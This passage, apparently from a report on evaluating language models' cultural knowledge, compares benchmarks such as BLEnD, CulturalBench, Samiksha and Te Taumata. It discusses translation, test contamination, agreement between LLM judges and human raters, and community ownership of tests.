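| Translate questions and answers | A translation program and a bilingual checker | One model's performance in different languages | Anything local |
| Have insiders answer a shared template | Several people per question in every place | Answers to the same question in different places | Topics that matter in only one place |
| Let insiders choose the questions | Writers, other insiders as checkers, and many discarded questions | Different models on the same place | How well a model knows one place compared with another, unless testers collect more data |

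Translation works for questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as questions about chemistry. If a model answers these better in English than in Indonesian, it probably reads English better. But a question about American history still tests knowledge of America after it is translated into Indonesian.

### One template for many places

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known template benchmark. At least two native speakers from each of 16 countries and regions wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six subjects, including food, family and work. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country, which left 500, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They replaced "your country" with each place's name, and native speakers translated the questions into 12 other languages.

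Five people from each place then answered each question in their own language. They could give up to three short answers, or say that they did not know or the question did not apply to their culture. All of them had lived in the place for more than half their lives, except in the North Korean group. One or two reviewers per place threw out nonsensical answers and merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep". The most popular answer to a question got an average of 3.16 votes out of five. In the short-answer version, a model's reply is correct if it contains any answer that people gave. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is a popular local answer and the wrong ones come mostly from other countries.

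The 16 models from 2024 averaged 79% on short-answer questions about the United States in English and 12% on those about Ethiopia in Amharic. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to 33 pairs of language and place and ran a competition on it. On the new sets, GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, answered 92.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with a simple prompt, but only 59.5% of the short-answer ones. Its short-answer scores ranged from 31% for Morocco in Arabic to 85% for Singapore in English. The best competitors reached 94.8% on multiple choice and, using GPT-5.2, 59.5% on short answers, though stronger models have come out since.

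Part of the gap between the two formats comes from the scoring. A program marks the short answers by matching words, so it misses correct answers written in unexpected forms. When one team had people mark the Persian answers, the score rose by 18 points.

### Questions from people's own lives

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) let people choose their own topics. Participants described something they had seen in daily life, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues. An AI helper turned the description into a question with four options, which the participant could edit, try on a model and make harder. This produced more than 3,600 questions, and the researchers kept just over 3,000 as relevant. For each question, five people who had the relevant nationality and grew up in the place then marked every option they thought correct. The researchers kept a question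 only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which left 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions.

People in different places chose different topics. Food accounted for 39% of the Italian questions, and religion for 24% of the Israeli ones. A template cannot reveal such differences because it fixes the number of questions on each subject. But those percentages represent 14 and 10 questions, so Italy has about 36 questions in all. If a model gets half of them right, its score has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which is too wide for most comparisons between countries.

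The strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, scored 89.6% on the multiple-choice version, close to the human score of 92.4%. The human score was bound to be high because Chiu and colleagues had discarded the questions on which people disagreed. o1 scored 61.4% on a harder version, in which a model must judge each of the four options true or false and gets credit only if all four are right. Models did especially badly on questions with more than one correct answer, such as which utensils Chinese people use every day, where the answers include both chopsticks and spoons.

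The four-out-of-five rule can also remove questions that only a minority can answer. Questions about Welsh customs failed at first because the British checkers, many of them from outside Wales, said they did not know. The researchers noticed and sent the questions to people in Wales. They could do the same for groups in the United States, but for most other countries the recruitment platform could not select people by region or ethnicity. A question about Minangkabau inheritance would probably have failed if five people from Jakarta had checked it.

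### Whose question a template asks

A shared template is less emic than it looks. Insiders supply all the answers, and in BLEnD's case they also wrote the original questions, but a question that a Spaniard wrote about Spain becomes an outsider's question once somebody translates it and puts it to a Korean. For the 17 new sets, Ousidhoum and colleagues translated the existing questions or changed the name of the country, rather than asking local people for questions.

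The filtering matters even more than who wrote the questions. Myung and colleagues dropped questions that fitted only one country, and for the multiple-choice version they also dropped any question that anyone in the 16 places had marked as not applicable. These rules would exclude a question about what a mother's brother may decide about ancestral land. The remaining questions cover topics that all the places share, and the test measures how the places differ on those topics. The test therefore works like an etic study, even though the answers are in insiders' own terms.

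Some of the answers suggest that a question's meaning changed in translation. Asked about a popular weekend activity for a family with a child, Americans mentioned parks and bowling, while three people in Northern Nigeria said sweeping and one said washing. The Hausa version of the question uses *aikin gida*, which means housework, so these answers probably reflect the translation more than what Nigerian families do on weekends, but a model that replied "visiting relatives" would still be marked wrong.

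Other questions suit all 16 places. Families in each place gather on some holiday, and insiders supplied the answers, such as Chuseok in South Korea and Bihu in Assam. Asking everyone the same thing also gives a company some basis for saying that its model knows less about West Java than about Mexico. On balance, though, a template test records insiders' answers to outsiders' questions. A high score is evidence that a model knows local answers on shared topics, but not that it knows what people in the place think is worth asking.

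### Native questions without the country's name

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, also object that BLEnD's templates name the country in every question, which cues the model to consider that country's culture. People in Lisbon do not add "in Portugal" when they ask a chatbot something.

The guidelines for question writers give examples of good and bad questions. A question should be short and factual, with one correct answer that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal would know. People in other Portuguese-speaking countries should give a different answer. The question should sound natural in conversation without naming Portugal, and ideally ChatGPT should get it wrong. The guidelines deliberately leave "Portuguese culture" undefined. Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote the questions, and 327 remained after a separate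 team checked them. For comparison, the checkers also prepared 232 BLEnD questions in Portuguese by correcting a machine translation and adding the answers.

Branco and colleagues gave both sets to seven models. These included Llama, a general model, and Gervásio, which is Llama with extra training on Portuguese, each in two sizes. Each model answered once with no context and once after being told to assume the context of Portuguese culture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

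| Model | Native questions | Native questions, with instruction | BLEnD questions | BLEnD questions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |

Without the instruction, the larger Gervásio beat the larger Llama by 14 points on the native questions and by less than 2 on the BLEnD questions. Branco and colleagues conclude that native questions better distinguish a culturally specialised model from a general one. Only the larger pair of models supports this conclusion, since the smaller pair differed by just 1.5 points.

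With the instruction, Llama 70B got eight more questions right than Gervásio 70B, and Gemini gained 42 points and beat both. The general models could already give most of these answers. Gervásio's advantage was that it tended to answer for Portugal without being told to. Branco and colleagues regard the instruction as an artificial aid that inflates the scores, but a company can add it to its chatbot's settings in one line, so the higher scores are the ones that matter to the company. The scores without the instruction show what a Portuguese person gets from a general chatbot that nobody has set up for Portugal.

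The guidelines also limit what the writers can ask. Branco and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for collecting encyclopedic facts that anyone can find online, but requiring a single factual answer leads their own writers back to such facts. Their examples of good questions include who the first king was and how many World Cups the national team has won. A better one asks for the "capital of stone soup", which is the town of Almeirim. They reject a question about who is right in the abortion debate, which makes sense for automatic scoring but rules out much of what people in a culture argue about. Preferring questions that ChatGPT gets wrong will also tend to make ChatGPT look worse than models that weren't used to select the questions.

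### Asking in the local language

Templates might also hide knowledge that a model can use only in a particular language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, avoided templates for this reason. They took questions in 13 languages from regional benchmarks, many of which draw on local exams, and had native speakers pick out the cultural ones. They translated these into English and gave both versions to about 80 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

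To separate cultural knowledge from skill in the language, Zhang and colleagues also used questions with no local content and calculated

knowledge gap = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, general questions)

They measured each difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. On general questions, every model did better in English, by 0.79 on average, which is the difference between scoring 50% and 31%. Results on cultural questions were mixed, with the local language ahead by 0.48 for Chinese and 0.42 for French. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

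These results do not show that templates hide local knowledge, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a template. BLEnD does use templates, and models still did better on it in the local language for Spanish and Chinese, though worse for Amharic and Sundanese. Translation may also account for some of the knowledge gap. The general questions were originally in English and the cultural ones in the local languages. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it lowers local-language scores on the general questions and English scores on the cultural ones, and both effects widen the gap. A direct test of templates would give the same models template questions and native questions on the same subjects, in both languages.

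The language of the questions can also change which model scores highest. On BLEnD's Chinese questions about China, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 beat every other model. On CulturalBench, which is only in English, later models from Qwen and DeepSeek scored below GPT-4o on East Asia. The two tests used different model versions, but Zhang and colleagues also found that Chinese-made models benefit more than others from questions in Chinese. An English test is therefore likely to underrate a regional model whose users don't write in English.

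### Finding weak questions

Insiders can write clichés too, but testers can check for them before testing any chatbot. Chiu and colleagues had a program ignore the question and pick the option closest in meaning to the country's name. It was right 40.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model may be able to answer the same questions just by associating chopsticks with China. GPT-4 gave clichéd wrong answers on BLEnD, repeatedly answering questions about food in West Java with *seblak*, one of the region's most famous dishes.

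Testers can find questions that a web search can answer by running the same model with and without a search tool. Such questions are a problem only if the score is meant to measure more than access to facts. Everyday habits seem fairly hard to look up, probably because people rarely write them down. In the 2026 competition, the best short-answer system searched a store of local documents before GPT-5.2 replied, and it only equalled GPT-4.1 answering without searching. Another team found that looking things up improved answers about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes worsened answers about Britain and the United States.

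When a few educated people speak for everyone, the problem is harder to detect because their questions and answers may agree perfectly, so testers have to look at who took part. Of the 40 people who answered for Indonesia in BLEnD, 78% had a university degree, 80% were under 40, and only 5% had lived in Indonesia all their lives. Ethiopia's answers came from five men under 40, all with degrees. The participants in *CulturalTeaming* (2024), which produced the first version of CulturalBench, were students in a university course on language technology. Frequent "don't know" answers are one warning sign. They averaged 1.9 per question in Northern Nigeria, compared with 0.4 in South Korea. A better check is whether people unlike the writers, such as farmers or grandmothers, recognise the finished questions.

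Questions can also leak into the material that developers use to build their systems. The system with GPT-5.2 scored between 93.6% and 100% on the 16 BLEnD sets that had been public since 2024, but averaged 59.5% on the new ones. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers had trained GPT-5 and Gemini on the old questions. For the 14 places in the old sets where the system answered in both English and a local language, its two scores differed by at most 0.6 points, while on the new sets they differed by up to 16. This would be expected if the system had access to the published answers, which come in both languages. Those answers may have been in its document store rather than in GPT-5.2 itself. Testers can guard against both kinds of leak by keeping some questions private, as Branco and colleagues do, and by writing new ones for each round.

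### When one group writes harder questions

If each group writes its own questions, a model's scores for two places may differ just because one group's questions are harder. The Rasch model, which Zhang and colleagues used, gives the chance of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the chatbot's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. Suppose every Minangkabau question has a difficulty of 1, every Javanese question has a difficulty of 0, and the chatbot's ability is 1 in both cultures. It will score 50% on the Minangkabau questions and 73% on the Javanese ones, and the company will think it knows Java better. But the scores would be exactly the same if the questions were equally hard, with a difficulty of 0, and the chatbot's ability were 0 for West Sumatra and 1 for Java. Only θ − b affects the score. Testing more chatbots would not settle which explanation is right,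 since all of them might know less about West Sumatra.

Members of the two groups can supply the missing information by answering the same questions as the chatbot. Suppose Minangkabau adults who did not write the questions score 60% on their group's set, and Javanese adults score 95% on theirs. The chatbot is then 10 points behind members in West Sumatra and 22 points behind in Java. In log-odds, which equal θ − b, the gaps are 0.4 and 1.9. The difficulty b cancels out of each gap because the chatbot and the members answered the same questions. The chatbot is therefore closer to members in West Sumatra, even though its score is lower there.

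This comparison assumes that the two groups of adults know their own cultures equally well. It would fail if the company recruited village elders in one place and students in the other.

### Tasks instead of trivia

To test whether a chatbot acts acceptably, insiders can write situations for it to handle. Branco and colleagues describe one such test, TaarofBench, which uses role-play to check whether models follow the Persian politeness rituals known as *taarof*. They consider it too narrow to measure cultural alignment. That criticism is fair if the aim is to assess alignment with Persian culture as a whole, but a company whose chatbot will decline invitations in Tehran needs this test.

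A high score on facts may be a poor guide to how a model handles a task. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a study in which researchers asked eight open models, none larger than 70 billion parameters, the same questions about 170 countries and calculated which countries each model treated as similar. All eight treated food like currency, as if neighbouring countries shared no ingredients or dishes.

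The researchers then had six models recommend recipes to simulated users. GPT-4o played the users, drawing on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers, and an automated judge scored 1,200 conversations. The Llama models, which had represented the similarities between countries relatively well, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. The Gemma models, which score well on older factual tests, did worse. Six models are too few to establish a general rule.

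Seven of the volunteers also rated some of the conversations without knowing which model had produced them. They ranked the models much as the judge did, but they found the breakfast recipes repetitive, shallow and full of clichés. The judge's ranking had shown which model was best, but not that insiders would find even the best recipes disappointing.

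## Having a community set the criteria

Minangkabau villagers could write every question in the Indonesian company's test and still have no say in what counts as a good answer. Suppose one question asks what a young man should do when his uncle wants to sell a rice field that belongs to the mother's line. The company might score answers for accuracy and completeness. Villagers might care more about whether an answer sends him to the right relative first, or whether he could read it aloud at home without shaming anyone.

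| What villagers do | What the company still decides |
|---|---|
| Answer the company's questions | What to ask, what counts as a good answer, and what happens to the results |
| Write the questions | What counts as a good answer, and what happens to the results |
| Choose what counts as a good answer | What happens to the results |
| Control the test and its results | Whether to change the chatbot |

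A standard becomes emic when members choose what counts as a good answer, because the test then judges answers in the members' own categories. Having members write the questions brings in local subjects, but if the company scores the reply to a villager's question about land for completeness, and nobody in the village would judge it in those terms, the standard is still an outsider's. Control of the test is a separate matter. A village council could own a test and fill it with Hofstede's questions, and an outsider like Goodenough can describe people's categories without giving them control. Control matters in practice because whoever holds the test can drop or weaken the members' criteria once the members are no longer involved.

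Many projects fall between these rows. *Introducing IndQA* describes OpenAI's test of Indian languages and culture. Experts wrote the grading criteria and ideal answers, and reviewed one another's work until they approved it, while OpenAI runs the test and reports the scores. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) built a test from indigenous Igbo sources and had native speakers verify it. They distinguish linguistic quality and pragmatic proficiency from "epistemic fidelity" and "representational richness". Most models did badly on epistemic fidelity and representational richness even in English, and asking in Igbo mainly lowered linguistic quality and pragmatic proficiency.

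Epistemic fidelity is an emic criterion if Igbo speakers themselves make the distinction it names, even though an Igbo elder is unlikely to use the phrase. Goodenough likewise used an English label for Trukese households.

### Winks and twitches

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined three boys who each quickly close one eye. The first has a twitch, the second is winking at a friend, and the third is making fun of the wink. A camera would record much the same movement each time. A *thin* description reports the movement. A *thick* description explains what the boy was doing, which takes some knowledge of what winks are for and of the boy's intended audience.

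Clifford Geertz made thick description the central task of ethnography, the anthropologist's detailed account of how a group of people live. The idea resembles Pike's example of the two identical speeches in parliament. But Pike hoped to arrive at a definite set of units, whereas Geertz thought that interpretation had no natural end. A thick description tries to convey what members of the group mean, but Geertz admitted that it is still an anthropologist's interpretation of their interpretations.

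*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to testing. In a *thick evaluation*, community members discuss what an output means to them and judge it by those meanings. The four researchers, all at Google, studied pictures rather than text.

### What 37 people saw in pictures of home

The researchers worked with local partners to recruit 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India, seeking participants from across local social divisions, such as religion. Each participant wrote prompts that combined an identity with a landmark or event, for example "a group of Punjabi women in front of Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore". A researcher generated the pictures and asked each participant whether the pictures were a good representation of their cultural experience. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation"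 undefined.

The participants then met in workshops of about four hours, in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and online in India. They discussed the pictures, tried to improve them by rewriting prompts, and talked about the results. The researchers drew five criteria from the transcripts and the earlier comments.

| Criterion | What participants looked for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a particular object looks as it does in life | Participants could not get a correct picture of the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure |
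| Missingness | Whether something they expected was absent | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, showed no beaches |
| Specificity | Whether details belonged to their own group or another | Long dresses and hijabs in a Pakistani picture looked Arab |
| Coherence | Whether the parts of a picture belonged together | Women at the Press Club wore jewellery, as if for a picnic, though women go there to protest |
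| Connotation | What the picture implied about the people in it | The Pakistani men all had beards |

A tester can check the Lotus Tower against a photograph. The Press Club picture is harder to check because nothing in it is impossible, and only somebody who knows why women go there would see the mistake. Such knowledge also goes out of date. One participant said that the women in a picture of Punjab covered their heads as her mother and grandmother had, but that nobody in the villages does so now.

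An ordinary rating form would have lost much of this. A rater asked to score "accuracy" from 1 to 5 would have to fit the complaint about the jewellery into that category or leave it out. Qadri and colleagues argue that large surveys of raters share this weakness, even when the raters come from the right place, because the people who commission them have already decided what the feedback can be about.

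Participants also disagreed about what the pictures were for, and more facts about Pakistan or Kashmir would not settle these disagreements. In Pakistan, one woman wanted pictures of women in traditional dress because few women wear anything else in the bazaar, although she liked crop tops. A man answered that one picture in four could show a modern woman. Another participant thought ambassadors would want a spotless Pakistan, "but we want to have stray cats" and electricity poles. A Kashmiri woman said that adding women in hijabs, which might count as diversity elsewhere, only repeated the majority where she lived.

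Sometimes people could see that a picture was wrong but could not explain why, saying only things like "there's a vibe". The researchers conclude that a rubric, a set of written scoring criteria, cannot always capture what community members know. A tester could borrow the linguists' method of changing one thing and asking again, for instance by replacing the jewellery with placards and asking whether the vibe is gone.

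The five criteria are the researchers' own summary. The paper describes no step in which participants reviewed the list or sorted new pictures with it, so Sri Lankans might draw the categories differently. Harris's charge that ethnographers teach their informants how to answer also applies. One participant said that after the discussion "we will all have a more keen eye", which helps with finding faults but makes it harder to learn what people notice unprompted. Participants commented alone before they met, which was a good precaution because a tester can compare their remarks from before and during the discussion.

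The method produced criteria but no scores, so the Indonesian company could not use it to find out whether this year's chatbot is better than last year's. Qadri and colleagues accept that thick evaluation is slow and hard to scale. They do not claim that their criteria hold outside the three countries, and they leave open how the method should change for text. They also want to keep thin tests for matters such as the shape of a tower.

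### A procedure that produces scores

Samiksha, an Indian project named after a Sanskrit word for careful analysis, tries to get both criteria and scores from the people who will use a chatbot. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, report a pilot on health advice that ran from June to August 2025. The partners were Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public participation in AI, and Karya, which offers paid data work to Indians with few other opportunities. Another team could copy the procedure:

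1. **Interview organisations that know the users.** The researchers talked to representatives of five civil-society organisations working in health, four of which already had chatbots, about what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad.
2. **Turn the interviews into topics.** They grouped their notes into 15 topics and then eight broader themes, such as maternal health and senior care, and added a category for everything else.
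3. **Have native speakers write the questions.** Fifteen paid workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, wrote 810 questions that they might put to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Coordinators gave feedback to keep out vague questions and ones that sounded like a textbook.
4. **Collect the answers.** Three models, Sarvam-M, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, answered every question in the role of a health expert, with the same word limit.
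5. **Have native speakers rate each answer.** A group of 23, including 12 of the question writers, chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded a spoken reason for each rating.
6. **Have them compare answers.** Raters saw two answers to the same question, said which they preferred and explained why aloud. The researchers gave no guidance on what makes an answer better.

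The workers earned 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation task. If one task covers one answer or one pair, a single round of ratings and comparisons would cost about 97,000 rupees, plus 8,100 for the questions, or roughly 1,200 US dollars in all. Training and coordination are extra and probably cost more than that, because the workers at first found it hard to write questions without strict rules.

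Many of the questions concern family as much as medicine. A team translating a medical exam would not have found the following three. One woman had had a Caesarean, and now that everybody was telling her to have another child, she wanted a normal delivery. Another person asked whom to believe when the older women at home say to breastfeed straight after birth and the hospital's doctors prevent it. A third had heard from a friend that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children.

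But the researchers' examples influenced what people wrote. An example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites, and one about avoiding mango and jackfruit in pregnancy may have prompted a question about papaya leaves. The team had workers adapt 260 questions from a real chatbot's logs into each language, but left them out of the evaluation because many made no sense without the rest of the conversation. The remaining questions were less urgent than those people ask in practice, and the team suggests adding more questions from logs and online forums.

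Hamna and colleagues chose not to write reference answers, which testers often use to score replies. Good ones would have taken a lot of experts' time. They also argue that the questions have no single right answer, and that a fixed one would bring back the institutional bias they wanted to avoid. Their argument is convincing for the woman with the Caesarean, whose decision depends partly on what she wants, but less so for the question of whether papaya leaves help against dengue, where an expert could at least list the claims that would make an answer dangerous.

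### What people and LLM judges preferred

The researchers also had two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, apply the same criteria. On average, people and the LLM judges ranked the three models similarly, with Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. But the LLM judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while people's ratings were lower and more varied. In the direct comparisons, people preferred Qwen3, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M, which the team had included partly to see whether it would favour its own answers, preferred Qwen3.

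Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. Each judge's scores correlated with people's at about 0.13 and with the other judge's at about 0.40. The judges therefore shared less than 2% of the variation in their scores with people and 16% with each other (the square of each correlation). Agreement was weakest on helpfulness, where the correlation with people's scores was 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M.

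The 0.13 correlation alone doesn't show how well the judges track human opinion. When nearly every answer gets full marks, there is little variation left to correlate with anything. The human ratings also contain noise, and the paper does not report how closely human raters agreed with one another. A judge's correlation with human ratings can't be expected to exceed the square root of those ratings' reliability. If two people rating the same answers correlated at only 0.05, even a perfect judge would reach about 0.22, and 0.13 would be respectable. If they correlated at 0.50, a perfect judge could reach about 0.71, and a score of 0.13 would mean the judges were missing nearly everything that people respond to. Hamna and colleagues take the wider spread of human ratings as a sign of finer judgement. People's comments on missing details and awkward language support that, but some of the spread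 could equally be inconsistency.

We can safely conclude that these two judges could not replace the raters. The team suggests using LLM judges for a first sort and people for the most important decisions.

### How much of the standard was the community's

The four criteria, clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, could appear on a rating form in any country. The organisations had also wanted a chatbot to find out what the user had left out before advising her, to reassure her without giving orders, and to consider her family instead of treating her as someone who decides alone. Hamna and colleagues say they reduced the organisations' advice to four criteria because non-experts would apply them and each conversation consisted of one question and one answer.

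That explains only part of the loss. A single reply can still ask the user a question, and a rater can easily tell whether advice on diet takes into account who cooks. The criterion about families was the most distinctively Indian of the organisations' suggestions, but the scores don't measure it separately. Raters may have considered it under helpfulness, but the results don't show whether they did.

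The direct comparisons come closer to an emic standard because raters could prefer an answer for any reason. Their spoken explanations are probably the project's best source of criteria. A team copying the procedure could run the comparisons first and base the rating form on the reasons raters give repeatedly.

The organisations also disagreed. One favoured a reassuring, slightly optimistic answer that sends the user to a nearby clinic, and another wanted complete facts with references. The organisations reported that community health workers liked short answers, while patients and carers liked longer, gentler ones. The researchers considered the final criteria broad enough to accommodate these differences. They may be, but raters who think like health workers will then interpret "completeness" differently from raters who think like patients.

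Who took part also matters. Of the 15 question writers, 14 had studied beyond high school, all were between 19 and 36, and all used chatbots regularly. Hamna and colleagues value this regular use because it makes the workers typical chatbot users. But many of the organisations work with low-income and rural people, who may have little schooling and could soon be using such chatbots through a health worker's phone. The interviews were meant to bring in those people's concerns, but the organisations' representatives stressed that their own impressions were no substitute for hearing from users.

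The organisations received no payment, although their knowledge shaped the themes and criteria. The researchers kept the sessions short because the organisations had little time, and plan to introduce payment as the work grows. Until then, an organisation that can't spare staff for unpaid work has less influence on the standard.

Finally, raters said they found accuracy hard to judge, even though the form asked only for their general impression. Hamna and colleagues agree that accuracy and safety need separate criteria for experts. The same problem arose with Harris's calves. Community members are the best authority on whether advice would cause a quarrel at home, but their agreement cannot establish that a remedy works.

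### A larger round with different criteria

The project then expanded to 11 languages, including Indian English, and added law, education and finance. Bhat, Hamna and colleagues describe this round in *Samiksha*. Native speakers wrote 23,785 questions, and the team tested 17 models, including GPT-5. People rated 14 of the models.

The rating form addressed some of the criticisms of the pilot. Raters said whether they would trust the answer completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to look at it, instead of judging its accuracy. Laypeople can answer this, though they can also trust a well-written mistake. Under a new criterion, raters judged whether the answer showed an understanding of their local context. One option was that nobody there would ask such a question, so raters could reject the question itself, which few benchmarks allow.

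The models differed most on local knowledge, with a gap of 0.30 between best and worst on a scale from 1 to 3. When Indians asked in Bengali how to pay an electricity bill online, one model recommended payment services from Bangladesh. The prompts did not include the user's location, so the model's guess was understandable, but it would have been better to ask where the user lived.

In Bhat and colleagues' study, four LLM judges ranked GPT-5 first, both when they scored answers singly and when they compared them, but people scoring answers singly ranked it last of 14 models. Overall, Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.27 between humans and LLMs. If there were no ties, they ordered about 64% of pairs the same way, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suspect that the LLM judges favour something in GPT-5's style, which, judging by raters' complaints,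 was wordy, full of jargon and poorly adapted to India.

But people also disagreed with themselves. When they compared two answers, they ranked GPT-5 second of the 14, behind Google's Gemma 3 27B. The scoring rule may explain part of this. For content and for language, raters ticked faults from a list, and an answer scored 3 with no faults, 2 with one and 1 with two or more. An answer whose only fault is length, which the rater would trust after checking and which shows full local knowledge, gets

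(2 + 3 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 2.5

for content, language, trust and local knowledge. That is below the average of 2.57, however useful the answer is. In a direct comparison, the same rater can decide that a thorough answer is worth its length. Bhat and colleagues did not test this explanation. Raters also called both answers bad in 23.8% of comparisons, which is hard to square with an average of 2.57 out of 3. Members' judgements clearly depend a good deal on the form that somebody gives them to fill in.

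Giving the LLM judges examples of human ratings helped. Sarvam-M's agreement with people rose by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in the revised ranking. The examples came only from cases where both human raters agreed completely, so a judge could learn little from them about cases where people differ.

The team also held workshops with 11 experts from six organisations, whose advice was more specific than the criteria on the rating form. Health experts said that a chatbot should never suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because frightened people will choose the remedy and delay seeing the doctor. An expert from Nagaland, in India's north-east, said that young people there often hope to move to a big city and train in beauty and spa work, while the models kept recommending digital courses. A developer could use criteria like these to work out what to change,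 but none of them is among the four used to produce the scores.

CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives an example from law. A woman writes, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her and that she wants to be safe but doesn't want him in jail. A chatbot answers in English with the section of the law under which she can complain. The answer may be legally sound, but it doesn't address her wish to keep him out of jail. CIP's alternatives, in the same mixture of languages, offer a confidential helpline or explain that a protection order is different from sending him to prison. CIP also reports that experts' judgements matched those of the community raters, but gives no figures.

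In both rounds, the organisations advised and the three partners made the final decisions. CIP wants civil-society groups to have methods they can "own, adapt, and use together", and says a team in Sri Lanka has already run a small version.

### When the community owns the test

The clearest example of ownership comes from New Zealand, though it concerns speech recognition, a narrower task than understanding a culture. The elders of Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station in the far north, asked it to build tools for their people, and it needed software to transcribe decades of recorded interviews. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) describes Te Taumata, the test the station built for that software.

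They first marked FLEURS, a widely used multilingual speech test, as they would a student's work. Its Māori sentences, translated from Wikipedia, mention Māori people four times, always in connection with their arrival about 800 years ago. For heavy traffic, the translator used *taumaha*, which describes a physical or emotional weight. The recordings seemed to have only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language poorly.

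Te Taumata contains recordings of 37 speakers in interviews, conversations and community gatherings. Its most important part, Native Sound, covers four elders born before 1930 who grew up mostly without English at home. Other parts cover younger first-language speakers, people who learned Māori later, New Zealand English, and speech that switches between the two languages. The team measures the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate fell from 27% for the station's first model to 10%.

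Because the community owned the test, a different model counted as better. As the station's software improved on the elders' speech, its FLEURS scores steadily fell, so a team guided by FLEURS would have thought the software was getting worse. The software also lost a little accuracy on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech, which Duncan and colleagues considered acceptable because the community's priority was to restore the sound of native speech.

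An outside developer would probably have put younger speakers and learners first, since Duncan and colleagues say they are the people most likely to use such technology. The elders' speech came first because the station wants a tool that gives learners a model to aspire to. This criterion is fully emic, since it makes little sense without the history of a language that governments tried to eradicate. It also reflects the priorities of particular people. The station's language experts made many of the choices, the recordings favour the northern dialect, and men dominate the bilingual part because they do most of the speaking at the gatherings where the team found that material.

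The station does not publish the test. Duncan and colleagues say that this protects the community's sovereignty over its language, though they share tools and benchmarks with others who work on Māori speech. Secrecy also keeps the recordings out of other developers' training data. But outsiders can't easily check the reported fall from 27% to 10%, and a sceptic could object that the same team built both the software and the test.

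Other communities want similar control for a more basic reason. Researchers often ask speakers of less-resourced languages for intensive labelling work without giving them recognition, money or a say in the resulting models, according to *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026). The paper lists several licences and sets of principles meant to leave ownership with the community, including the Māori Kaitiakitanga licence and the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License. Waatea News' *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026) reports on a framework by the technologist Karaitiana Taiuru that Māori communities can use to judge whether a whole AI system respects *tikanga*, or Māori custom, and Māori control of data. A chatbot could therefore give excellent answers and still fail because of how its developer obtained the recordings.

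The Indonesian company could settle these matters with a Minangkabau council before anyone writes a question. The council might keep the questions and ratings, let an outside auditor see them, and have the right to publish the scores even if they are bad. The company could not later soften the villagers' criteria, and buyers would have more reason to believe a good result.

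## Scoring answers when insiders disagree

Even if a Minangkabau council owns the test, its members will not all mark the chatbot's answers the same way. Suppose the company asks 100 Minangkabau adults, 60 in villages and 40 in the city of Padang, about the young man whose uncle wants to sell a rice field that belongs to the mother's line. Each adult says whom the young man should speak to first. The company then asks two models the same question 100 times each. All the figures in the table are invented.

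| Answer | Villagers | City dwellers | All members | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head of the lineage | 48 | 8 | 56 | 80 | 50 |
| His mother | 12 | 24 | 36 | 0 | 40 |
| A notary | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| The police | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

### Four scoring rules

If only the majority's answer counts as correct, Model A wins by 80% to 50%. If any answer that some members give counts, Model B wins by 100% to 80%, because nobody would start with the police. The company can also compare each model's whole spread of replies with the members' spread:

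match = Σ min(p(d), q(d))

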